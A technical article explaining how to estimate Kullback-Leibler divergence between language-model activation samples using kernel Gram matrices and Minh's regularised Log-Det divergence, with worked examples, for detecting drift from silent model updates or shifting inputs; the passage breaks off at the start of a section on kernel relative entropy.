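# Estimating Kullback-Leibler divergence between neural network activations from finite samples: when Gram-matrix estimates can be trusted to detect drift

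## Activation distributions, divergences and Gram matrices

Each layer of a neural network receives a vector of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. The vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input is an *activation*. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one activation per token at every layer. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), attention moves information between token positions, a small feed-forward network works on each position separately, and both add their results to a running vector, also called the hidden state or the residual stream. This vector has 4,096 entries in Gaperon, a 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines.

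Anyone who can record a model's activations can check whether they have changed by comparing an older set of activation vectors with a newer one. The standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is simple to define but much harder to estimate from a limited number of high-dimensional vectors.

### Activations as a sample

If the same model reads the same prompt twice, the activations hardly differ. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compared them across batch sizes and numerical precisions and found that the noise at the prompt was small and had no systematic direction. In 32-bit arithmetic, the prompt activations of the open model families Llama and Qwen were bit-identical across batch sizes. So nearly all the variety in a collection of activations comes from the inputs. If we fix a layer and draw inputs at random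 from a stream of text, the activation is a random vector whose distribution depends on both the model and the stream.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, collected such a sample by running three small language models on a public set of documents, each cut at 1,024 tokens. They picked one million token positions at random and recorded the vector at each. For one layer, the result is a table with a million rows and one column per dimension. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that can record from live traffic by attaching hooks to a running model and writing a record for every chosen token and layer. Its monitors run separately from text generation, and by default a slow monitor loses data so that users never wait for it. A sample from live traffic may therefore have gaps, perhaps at the busiest times.

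*Drift* is a change in the distribution of activations, over time or between model versions, whatever the cause. Researchers have looked for drift caused by changes in the model and by changes in the inputs.

*Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) points out that supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and domain specialisation all change a model's internal representations. A developer who has trained a model to write better legal summaries may want to know how much else changed.

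In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. The change can be to the model's weights, through further training or compression, or to the system around them, such as the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the rule that routes requests between models. From May 2024, DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat". None of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall sampled published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served is the one described in the safety documents. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 LLM API endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes from jumps in the returned token probabilities.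 When they asked some of the providers about these changes, they got either no reply or a refusal to share details.

Chauvin and colleagues worked from outputs because they had access to nothing else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that behaviour is the only evidence of drift for people without access to a model's internals. Only those who run the model, or an auditor to whom they give access, can compare activations. This comparison can detect some changes that do not alter the weights. For example, a new system prompt alters the context in which the model computes every later token, so it can change the activations too.

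The inputs can also change while the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Comparing activations might warn an operator when the traffic stops resembling the probe's training data. The two samples can also come from a single exchange. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) tries to catch hallucinations by comparing the hidden states of the model's answer with those of the prompt, which serve as the reference.

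### KL divergence and the Gaussian case

Let P and Q be two distributions with densities p and q. The KL divergence of P from Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over points drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each point is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if a region with positive probability under P has zero probability under Q.

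For two Gaussian distributions the integral has a closed form. Write $m_1, C_1$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the first and $m_2, C_2$ for those of the second. Then, in the arrangement that Hà (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences in reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, uses,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\,(m_2-m_1)^{\top}C_2^{-1}(m_2-m_1)\;+\;\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(C_2^{-1}C_1-I\big)-\log\det\big(C_2^{-1}C_1\big)\Big].$$

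The first half, the mean term, measures the shift between the two centres relative to the spread of the second distribution, so a shift of one unit counts for more in directions where the second distribution varies less. The expression in square brackets is the *Log-Det divergence* between the two covariance matrices, which does not depend on the means. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of $C_2^{-1}C_1$, which are ratios of variances, the bracket equals $\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1 - \log\lambda_i)$. Each term is zero when the ratio is 1 and positive otherwise.

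Two Gaussians with mean zero and covariances $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $B=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ give an example that can be worked by hand. From A to B, the variance ratios are 1/2 and 1. The ratio of 1 contributes nothing and the ratio of 1/2 contributes 0.5 − 1 + 0.693 = 0.193, so the KL divergence is half of that, about 0.097 nats. From B to A, the ratios are 2 and 1. The ratio of 2 contributes 2 − 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, so the KL divergence is about 0.153 nats.

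KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, draws from the wide distribution sometimes land far out, where the narrow one has very little density, and these raise the average log density ratio, whereas draws from the narrow distribution seldom land where the wide one has very little density. If the narrow Gaussian is the true one, each independent draw adds on average 0.097 to the log-odds in its favour, so it takes about 24 draws to make the odds ten times better. If the wide one is true, it takes about 15. Anyone monitoring drift therefore has to decide whether the reference sample goes first or second, and then keep that order.

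If the second centre also moves one unit along the first axis, the mean term is half of 1/2, or 0.25 nats, from A to B and half of 1, or 0.5 nats, from B to A. The totals rise to about 0.347 and 0.653 nats. In this example, a modest shift of the mean adds more to the divergence than doubling the variance does.

The closed form uses only means and covariances, so it misses other differences between distributions. Suppose one variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their means and variances match, so the formula returns zero even though the distributions are very different. One fix is to add a feature by replacing each number x with the pair (x, x²). The second entry has variance 0 in the first case and variance 2 in the second, so the covariance matrices now differ. Adding more features reveals more differences, and kernels make it possible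 to use infinitely many.

### Kernels, covariance operators and Gram matrices

A *kernel* is a function k(x,y) that scores the similarity of two points and equals an inner product of their feature vectors. The simplest is the linear kernel, $k(x,y)=x^{\top}y$, whose feature vectors are the points themselves. The pair (x, x²) belongs to the kernel xy + x²y². The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\big(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

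equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that the bandwidth σ sets. (It shares a formula with the Gaussian distribution and nothing else; using it does not assume that the data are Gaussian.) No finite list of features reproduces it. Its feature vector for a point x is a whole function, a bump centred on x, and the inner product of the bump at x with the bump at y is k(x,y). The space that these functions span, once one adds their limits, is the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. One never needs to write a feature vector down, because every calculation that uses only inner products can use kernel values instead.

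The *covariance operator* is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors, extended to infinitely many dimensions. To form it from a sample, subtract the average feature vector from each feature vector, multiply each result by its own transpose, and average the products. Hà, San Biagio and Murino note in *Log-Hilbert-Schmidt metric between positive definite operators on Hilbert spaces* that the linear kernel gives the ordinary covariance matrix. With the Gaussian kernel, the operator holds the variance of every function in the RKHS over the sample, which is much more than the variances and correlations of the raw coordinates.

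An infinite operator does not fit in a computer, but the *Gram matrix* does. It is the table of kernel values between all pairs of sampled points, n rows by n columns for n points, and its nonzero eigenvalues lead straight to those of the operator. Three points in the plane show why. Take

$$x_1=(1,0),\qquad x_2=(0,1),\qquad x_3=(-1,-1),$$

whose mean is zero, and use the linear kernel. The sample covariance matrix and the Gram matrix are

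$$C=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

C has eigenvalues 1 and 1/3, and K has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. Dividing K's eigenvalues by the sample size, 3, gives 1, 1/3 and 0, which are the eigenvalues of C plus an extra zero.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the three points, so that $C=\Phi\Phi^{\top}/3$ and $K=\Phi^{\top}\Phi$. Suppose $Kv=\lambda v$ with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by Φ gives $\Phi\Phi^{\top}(\Phi v)=\lambda\,(\Phi v)$, so Φv is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ/3. For example, v = (1, 1, −2) is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 3. The vector Φv is then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ = (3, 3), which lies along the diagonal, the direction in which these three points spread most. The same argument works from C to K, so the nonzero eigenvalues of C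 are exactly those of K divided by 3.

The argument holds for columns of Φ of any length. If we replace the linear kernel with a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, each column becomes an infinite feature vector, but K is still a 3 × 3 matrix. The feature vectors no longer average to zero, so we must first centre K by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the average of the whole matrix. The eigenvalues of the centred matrix, divided by 3, are about 0.338, 0.211 and 0. The first two are the only nonzero eigenvalues of the infinite-dimensional sample covariance operator, and the zero comes from the centring.

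A thousand activations produce a thousand-by-thousand Gram matrix whether each activation has two entries or 4,096, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. However, a Gram matrix for the million activations of Liu and Han would hold 10¹² kernel values, so in practice one works with a subsample. Finite samples also create a problem for the Gaussian formula, which needs an inverse and a determinant. The sample covariance operator from n points has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and in an infinite-dimensional space all the rest are zero, so the operator has no inverse and no usable determinant.

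Comparing two samples also requires the kernel values k(x,y), with x from one sample and y from the other. The eigenvalues of each operator measure how widely each sample spreads, but the divergence also depends on whether the two samples spread in the same directions, and only the cross-sample values contain that information.

### Why not estimate the densities?

In one dimension, one can estimate p and q from the two samples and put them into the definition of KL divergence, with no need for feature space. This is impractical in high dimensions, because estimating a density at some place requires sample points nearby, and hardly any point has near neighbours. The course notes *The curse of dimensionality* calculate, leaving constants aside, that matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes 63,096 points in eight. Their formula gives about 10¹⁶⁴⁰ for Gaperon's 4,096 dimensions.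 Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fitting the densities by comparing, around each point of the first sample, the distance to its neighbours in either sample, but they also need far more data as the dimension grows. For smooth densities with tails like a Gaussian's, Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, bound the bias by a rate of $N^{-2/(d+2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the size of the smaller sample and d the dimension. At d = 4,096, halving that quantity takes roughly 10⁶¹⁷ times as much data, and they prove that no other method can do much better over the same class of densities. KL divergence is especially hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the regions with the fewest points. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation* advises against using it to measure the error of fitted densities because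 the tails dominate it completely. The remaining options, as *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) suggests for high-dimensional data in general, are to exploit some structure in the distribution or to ask an easier question.

There are four main proposals for activations. Regularised Log-Det divergences apply the Gaussian formula to feature vectors in the RKHS, after adding a positive constant γ to every eigenvalue so that the inverse and determinant exist. Kernel relative entropy does not use Gaussians and puts the uncentred covariance operators into a matrix version of the KL formula. Two-sample tests check whether the distribution has moved, without measuring how far. The fourth proposal is to monitor a few chosen directions in activation space instead of the whole distribution.

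## The case for regularised Log-Det divergences

Regularised Log-Det divergences are largely the work of Hà Quang Minh. The Gaussian formula above comes from his paper *Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences in reproducing kernel Hilbert space and Gaussian process* (Minh, 2022). In it, he fits a Gaussian to each sample's feature vectors in the RKHS, then measures the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, with a correction that keeps it finite.

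A closed-form formula computes the regularised Log-Det divergence from two samples of activations, a kernel and a positive number γ, without fitting a density or training a classifier. The divergence responds to shifts in the average feature vector and to changes in variances and correlations. Minh proves a bound on its sampling error that does not explicitly depend on the number of entries in an activation.

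### Why the plain divergence is infinite

In finitely many dimensions, the KL divergence between two Gaussians is finite whenever both covariance matrices are invertible, but this is no longer true in infinitely many dimensions. Jacob Feldman and Jaroslav Hájek proved in 1958 that two Gaussian distributions on an infinite-dimensional space are either equivalent or mutually singular. *Equivalent* distributions agree on which events have probability zero, and the KL divergence between them is finite. If the distributions are *mutually singular*, some event has probability one under one and probability zero under the other, and the KL divergence is infinite.

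Equivalence requires two things. The first concerns the means. Take the shift of the mean along each eigenvector of $C_2$, divide it by the standard deviation in that direction, and square it; the sum over all directions must be finite. The second concerns the covariances, which must satisfy

$$C_1=C_2^{1/2}(I-S)\,C_2^{1/2},$$

where I is the identity and S is an operator whose squared eigenvalues have a finite sum. Mathematicians call such an operator *Hilbert-Schmidt*. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ share their eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of $I-S$ are the variance ratios $r_i$ of the Gaussian formula, so $\sum_i (r_i-1)^2$ must be finite. This fits the formula, because $r-1-\log r$ is close to $(r-1)^2/2$ when r is near 1.

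Tiny changes violate the second condition. If we multiply a Gaussian vector by a constant so that its variance rises by 1% in every direction, each direction adds only about 0.000025 nats, but there are infinitely many directions, so the total is infinite. A single draw is enough to tell the two distributions apart. If we divide each coordinate by its original standard deviation, square the results and average them over all directions, we get 1 for the original vector and 1.01 for the rescaled one.

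In *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon*, Santoro, Waghmare and Panaretos (2025) give rescaling as one example, then prove that any two different distributions, however similar, have mutually singular Gaussians in the RKHS. They assume that no single point has positive probability and that the kernel is *universal*, meaning that functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function that fades to zero at infinity. The Gaussian kernel is universal.

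If the density p is 20% higher than q throughout some region, a function concentrated on a small patch of that region has about 20% more variance under P. The region contains infinitely many patches that do not overlap, so infinitely many separate directions have a variance ratio near 1.2, which is why the sum diverges. Santoro and colleagues use uncentred covariance operators and Minh uses centred ones, but centring changes each operator by only a rank-one term, which is too little to make the sum finite.

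For activations, this means that the plain KL divergence between the matched Gaussians is zero or infinite. It is infinite if a developer has retrained the model from scratch, and equally infinite if one topic has become slightly more common in the traffic. (Text comes from a finite vocabulary, so strictly speaking activations take only finitely many values, but there are so many that the theorem is still a good guide.)

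### What the regularisation does

Minh's remedy is to add the same constant γ to every eigenvalue of both covariance operators. The regularised KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}^{\gamma}=\tfrac12\big\langle m_1-m_2,\,(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(m_1-m_2)\big\rangle+\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}(R-I)-\log\det R\Big],\qquad R=(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(C_1+\gamma I).$$

This is the earlier Gaussian formula with $C_1+\gamma I$ and $C_2+\gamma I$ in place of $C_1$ and $C_2$. Because both operators use the same γ, R differs from the identity only by an operator whose eigenvalues have a finite sum, so the trace and the determinant both exist. Minh (2019), in *Regularized divergences between covariance operators and Gaussian measures on Hilbert spaces*, points out that the result is finite for every pair of Gaussians and every positive γ. That includes covariance operators with zero eigenvalues, which finite samples always produce.

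In finite dimensions, the regularised KL divergence is the ordinary KL divergence after adding independent noise of variance γ to every direction of both Gaussians. Adding the same noise to both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the regularised value never exceeds the ordinary one. For example, the Gaussians with covariances diag(1,1) and diag(2,1) are 0.097 nats apart, which falls to 0.085 with γ = 0.1 and to 0.036 with γ = 1. In infinite dimensions, this picture is only a guide because such noise would have infinite total variance, but the formula still works.

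If a direction has variance λ under the second distribution and rλ under the first, regularisation changes the ratio from r to (rλ + γ)/(λ + γ). This ratio stays close to r when λ is far above γ but is close to 1 when λ is far below γ, so changes in directions with very low variance add almost nothing to the divergence. This is partly an advantage for monitoring, since rounding noise can easily dominate those directions.

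Minh's 2019 paper proves that, as γ shrinks to zero, the regularised KL converges to the true KL if the two Gaussians are equivalent and neither has a direction of zero variance. The 2022 paper restates this as its Theorem 6. The theorem does not cover singular Gaussians, but *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) shows that for these the regularised KL grows without limit. With a universal kernel on a compact space, the limit is therefore zero if the original distributions are the same and infinity if they differ at all.

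Brownian motion, the path of a particle that drifts at random, shows how fast the growth can be. On a time interval of length 1, its covariance operator has eigenvalues $1/((n-\tfrac12)\pi)^2$ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which begin 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016. Let the first process have twice the variance of the second. The ratio is then 2 in every direction, and the plain KL is infinite. The regularised KL is 0.43 nats at γ = 0.01, 4.3 nats at γ = 0.0001 and 43 nats at γ = 0.000001, so it grows as $\gamma^{-1/2}$. (Santoro and Panaretos, who also use this example, print a rate of $\gamma^{-3/2}$ because of a slip in the algebra. Their theorem does not rely on it.)

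Making γ very small therefore does not remove its influence. A reading of 4.3 nats means little without knowing the γ and kernel used to compute it, and two readings are comparable only if they were computed with the same γ and kernel.

### Computing it from Gram matrices

The operators $C_1$ and $C_2$ are infinite-dimensional, but Minh's Theorems 22 and 28 express the divergence between them in terms of kernel values. Let the first sample be $x_1,\ldots,x_m$ and the second $y_1,\ldots,y_n$. The computation has five steps.

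1. Fill in three tables of kernel values: $K_{XX}$ (m by m) within the first sample, $K_{YY}$ (n by n) within the second, and $K_{XY}$ (m by n) between them. $K_{YX}$ is the transpose of $K_{XY}$.

2. Centre and scale them. Let $J_m=I-\tfrac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of m ones, and define $J_n$ in the same way. Then set
$$U=\tfrac1m J_mK_{XX}J_m,\qquad V=\tfrac1n J_nK_{YY}J_n,\qquad W=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}J_mK_{XY}J_n .$$

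3. Compute the Log-Det part,
$$L=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,U}{\gamma}-\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Big(\frac{V}{\gamma}+\frac{W^{\top}W}{\gamma^2}\Big)\Big(I+\frac V\gamma\Big)^{-1}\Big]+\log\det\Big(I+\frac V\gamma\Big)-\log\det\Big(I+\frac U\gamma\Big).$$

4. Compute the mean part,
$$T=D^2-b^{\top}(\gamma I+V)^{-1}b .$$
Here $D^2$ is the average entry of $K_{XX}$ plus the average entry of $K_{YY}$ minus twice the average entry of $K_{XY}$. The vector b has one entry per point of the second sample. To get it, take each point's average similarity to the first sample, subtract its average similarity to the second, multiply the resulting vector by $J_n$ and divide by $\sqrt n$.

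5. Return $\mathrm{KL}^{\gamma}=T/(2\gamma)+L/2$.

U and V have the same nonzero eigenvalues as the two sample covariance operators, for the reason shown in the three-point example. W measures to what extent the two samples spread in the same directions. $D$, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the distance between the two samples' average feature vectors, and the second term of T adjusts this distance for the second sample's spread.

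Two samples of two numbers each are enough to check the recipe by hand. Let the first be {−1, 1} and the second {−1, 3}, with the linear kernel k(x,y) = xy and γ = 1. The means are 0 and 1, and the variances are 1 and 4. The matrices come out as

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

U has trace 1. V and $W^{\top}W$ both have the single nonzero eigenvalue 4, along the same direction, so

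$$L=1-\frac{4+4}{1+4}+\log 5-\log 2=0.316 .$$

For the mean part, $D^2=1$ and $b=(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$, which gives T = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The total is 0.1 + 0.158 = 0.258 nats. Adding 1 to each variance and putting the means and variances into the Gaussian formula gives the same number. Without regularisation, the total would be 0.443 nats.

The dimension of the activations affects only the first step, where longer vectors make each kernel value slower to compute. After that, the number of operations needed for the inverse and the determinants grows with the cube of the sample size. With 1,000 points in each sample, this is about a billion operations, which a laptop handles easily. With 100,000 points, it is a million times more, and each square matrix takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

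### Why the dimension drops out

Minh's proof uses a bound on the error of an average, treats covariance operators as averages, and shows that a small error in the operators causes only a small error in the divergence.

The bound on averages comes from Smale and Zhou, who derived it from a more general inequality of Pinelis. Let $\xi_1,\ldots,\xi_m$ be independent draws of a random vector in a Hilbert space, a space with an inner product and possibly infinitely many dimensions. Suppose that no draw is ever longer than R, and let σ² be the average squared length. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

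$$\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i-\mathbb E\,\xi\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{2R\log(2/\delta)}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} .$$

For vectors of length at most 1, a sample of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is at most 0.093, regardless of how many entries the vectors have. The expected squared error of the average is the total variance divided by m, because the cross terms between independent draws average out to zero. The total variance is at most R² in any number of dimensions.

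To apply this to covariance, Minh treats operators as vectors. The Hilbert-Schmidt operators form a Hilbert space of their own, in which the length of an operator, its *Hilbert-Schmidt norm*, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each sampled point x contributes one such operator to the average, the product of its feature vector with its own transpose, and the length of that operator is k(x,x). If k(x,x) never exceeds a constant κ², the bound applies. Write

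$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{2\log(c/\delta)}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(c/\delta)}{m}}$$

for the recurring factor, where c is a small whole number that depends on how many errors one wants to control at once. With c = 4, Minh's Theorem 24 puts the sample's average feature vector within $\kappa\,\varepsilon_m$ of the true one and its covariance operator within $3\kappa^2\varepsilon_m$ of the true one in Hilbert-Schmidt norm. The factor of 3 arises because centring brings in the error of the mean twice, on top of the error in the second moments.

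The last ingredient is the most delicate. The trace and the log-determinant in the regularised KL are each sensitive to the plain sum of many small eigenvalue errors, which can be large even when the sum of their squares is small. Taken together, they are much better behaved. If R has eigenvalues $1+\ell_i$, the Log-Det divergence is $\sum_i(\ell_i-\log(1+\ell_i))$. For small $\ell_i$, the logarithm cancels the first-order term and leaves about $\ell_i^2/2$, so only squares matter. Minh's Theorem 14 makes this precise:

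$$L\;\le\;\frac{\gamma+\|C_2\|}{\gamma^2}\,\|C_1-C_2\|_{\mathrm{HS}}^2 ,$$

where $\|C_2\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C_2$ and L here is the Log-Det part for the true operators. Theorem 15 gives a similar bound on how far the divergence moves when both operators change a little.

The same cancellation appears in the derivative of the Log-Det part with respect to $C_1$, which is given by the operator $(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}-(C_1+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Each inverse has infinitely many eigenvalues near $1/\gamma$, so neither has a finite Hilbert-Schmidt norm, but their difference equals $(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(C_1-C_2)(C_1+\gamma I)^{-1}$, whose Hilbert-Schmidt norm is at most $\|C_1-C_2\|_{\mathrm{HS}}/\gamma^2$.

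Putting the pieces together, Minh obtains Theorem 25. With c = 8 and probability at least 1 − δ, the Log-Det part computed from the samples differs from its true value by at most

$$\frac{12\kappa^4}{\gamma^2}\Big(1+\frac{2\kappa^2}{\gamma}\Big)^2\Big(2+\frac{\kappa^2}{\gamma}\Big)\Big[\varepsilon_m+\Big(1+\frac{2\kappa^2}{\gamma}\Big)\varepsilon_n\Big].$$

Theorem 29 extends this to the whole regularised KL. The new bound is half of the one above plus the error of the mean term, which is at most $\frac{2\kappa^2}{\gamma}(\varepsilon_m+\varepsilon_n)+\frac{6\kappa^4}{\gamma^2}\varepsilon_n$, with c = 16 throughout. The dimension of the data does not appear in the bound, but the constant grows roughly as $1/\gamma^6$ when γ is small.

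For large samples, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so about four times as much data halves it. This is much faster than Zhao and Lai's rate for nearest-neighbour estimates in high dimensions, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because those estimates target the true KL divergence, which is harder to estimate than the regularised KL that Minh's method targets.

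The guarantee assumes that the data lie in a complete, separable metric space, as any space of activation vectors is, and that the kernel is continuous and positive definite, with k(x,x) never exceeding some finite κ². It also assumes that the points within each sample are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which tokens from the same document are not. Finally, it assumes that γ is positive and stays fixed as the samples grow. Santoro and Panaretos let γ shrink in their own analysis, but slowly enough that γ⁴ times the smaller sample size still tends to infinity.

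The rate can still depend on dimension through κ, the constant in the kernel condition. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x,x) = 1 at every point, so κ = 1 in any dimension. For the linear kernel, k(x,x) is the squared length of the activation, which grows with the width of the model. It is about 4,096 for a vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1. Minh therefore describes the rate as completely dimension-independent only when κ is an absolute constant.

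### Why Wasserstein distance is different

Not every comparison of Gaussians has this property. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with mean zero, its square is

$$\mathrm{tr}(C_1)+\mathrm{tr}(C_2)-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_1^{1/2}C_2C_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2} .$$

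This needs no regularisation and is always finite. However, Minh notes that it is continuous in the *trace norm*, which adds up the absolute values of the eigenvalues instead of their squares. The trace norm does not come from an inner product, so the Pythagorean argument does not apply and Minh's bounds depend on the dimension.

The same estimate can have a large error in trace norm and a small one in Hilbert-Schmidt norm. Suppose the data are unit vectors pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The true second-moment matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, all equal to 1/4,096. A sample of 1,000 vectors spans at most 1,000 directions, so at least 3,096 of the estimated eigenvalues are zero, and the rest are too large on average because the eigenvalues still sum to 1. The trace-norm error is at least 1.51, out of a maximum of 2. The Hilbert-Schmidt error is typically about 0.03, because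 that norm squares the eigenvalue errors before adding them, and the squares of thousands of small errors add up to little.

The contrast is with exact Wasserstein distance and does not extend to all of optimal transport. Minh has shown elsewhere that the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of Wasserstein distance, is continuous in the Hilbert-Schmidt norm and has dimension-independent error bounds.

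### What the number measures

Minh's method does not assume that activations are Gaussian. Their distributions can have several clusters, strong skew or any other shape, provided that the kernel is bounded. The only Gaussians are two distributions that the method constructs in the RKHS by matching the samples' means and covariances. The feature vectors do not follow these Gaussians, which are summaries whose divergence has a closed form.

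The drawback is that the estimate converges to the regularised KL between the two summaries, which can be far from the KL divergence between the original distributions. With a universal kernel, the regularised KL between any two different distributions on a compact space can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a small enough γ, and it approaches zero as γ grows. It is therefore above the true KL at some values of γ and below it at others, so it is neither an estimate of the true KL nor a bound on it. It also can't be interpreted in terms of log-odds per draw, because that interpretation holds only for the true KL.

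The regularised KL can still distinguish different distributions if the kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that different distributions always have different average feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel is one example. Minh's Theorem 26 shows that, with such a kernel and at any fixed γ, the regularised KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, because any difference between their average feature vectors makes the mean term positive.

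The earlier pair of variables have matching means and variances, but one is always +1 or −1 and the other is Gaussian. The true KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions, so it cannot measure how much a distribution has moved. The regularised KL is finite, and it is positive because the squared distance between their average feature vectors is about 0.044 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ = 1.

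Santoro and colleagues give a reason for Minh's divergence to include covariances, even though the mean term is enough to detect every difference. They prove that two Gaussians in the RKHS with the two distributions' means but a common, pooled covariance are never mutually singular, so all of the infinite separation comes from the covariances. They infer that a method that uses only the means discards information, and they tested this on a small simulated problem. The data were 50-dimensional Gaussians, with 75 to 225 points per sample, and the correlation between neighbouring coordinates was 0.5 in one sample and 0.75 in the other. They used a KL divergence truncated to finitely many directions, which is closely related to Minh's regularised version. Over 100 simulated runs at each sample size, it detected the change more often than MMD did with the same kernel. This is one favourable case,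 since the change affected the correlations but not the means, but retraining a model could plausibly cause a change of that kind.

### Experiments and later work

Minh's experiments are modest in scope and illustrate the theorems. In the one closest to drift detection, Minh drew samples from two random mixtures of Gaussians, first in 5 dimensions and then in 100. Minh used the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²) with γ = 0.001 and increased the sample size from 10 to 1,000 points in steps of 10. Minh reports that the plots clearly show convergence independent of the dimension.

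None of the experiments used activations from a neural network, and both 2 and 100 dimensions are far fewer than the thousands of entries in a language model's activations. Minh's description gives no scale for the mixtures, which makes the result harder to interpret. If each coordinate had variance 1, two independent points in 100 dimensions would typically lie at a squared distance of about 200. The kernel value would then be around e⁻²⁰⁰, and every point would look completely unlike every other. Applying the method to activations would require choosing a bandwidth to suit the data, and the theorems don't specify one.

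In the other experiments, each observation is a random function, such as a temperature curve, rather than a point. Minh assumes that the functions come from two Gaussian processes, meaning that their values at any finite set of locations are jointly Gaussian. The two covariance functions replace the covariance operators in the RKHS. Minh approximates the regularised KL by evaluating each covariance function at m random locations, adding mγ to the diagonal of each resulting m-by-m matrix, and applying the ordinary formula for Gaussians. The error bounds again do not depend on dimension. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and up to 1,000 locations, the estimates stabilised as m grew, and they were much smaller for two similar processes than for two dissimilar ones.

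That setting also shows how much the bounded kernel helps. When the covariance functions are unknown and have to be estimated from N observed curves, the averaged values are Gaussian and therefore unbounded. Minh's bound still falls as $1/\sqrt N$, but it grows with powers of 1/δ, whereas the earlier bounds grew only with the logarithm. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases this bound far more than the earlier ones.

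In later work, Santoro and Panaretos use the regularised KL, with uncentred covariances, as the statistic for testing whether two samples share a distribution. To decide how large a value is suspicious, they pool the samples, reshuffle them at random many times and recompute the statistic each time, so the test does not rely on the theoretical constants. For bounded kernels, they also prove an error bound whose constant grows as 1/γ², much more slowly than the constant in Minh's bound.

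Minh and Nielsen (2025), in *Geometric Jensen-Shannon Divergence Between Gaussian Measures On Hilbert Space*, address the asymmetry of KL divergence. The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the KL divergence from each distribution to the average of the two. It is symmetric and always finite, but the average of two Gaussians is not Gaussian, and no closed formula for the divergence is known. Minh and Nielsen instead use the geometric mean of the two densities, which is Gaussian once rescaled to have total probability 1. Their regularised version is finite for any pair of Gaussians and, for equivalent Gaussians, converges to the exact value as γ tends to zero. With equal weights it is symmetric, so the order of the two samples would no longer matter.

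The applications Minh cites for this family of methods come from computer vision, where other researchers have used related divergences between RKHS covariance operators to recognise objects and classify textures. Those tasks require a divergence to rank images by similarity, which it can do well even if its value is far off. A drift alarm with a fixed threshold in nats needs the value itself to be accurate.

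## The case for kernel relative entropy

Minh's regularised KL is finite and easy to compute, but it neither estimates nor bounds the KL divergence between the activation distributions themselves. In *Information Theory with Kernel Methods*, Bach (2022) proposed a divergence that, sampling error aside, never exceeds the true KL divergence. It is also computed from Gram matrices, but without fitting Gaussians.

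### A covariance operator as a list of probabilities

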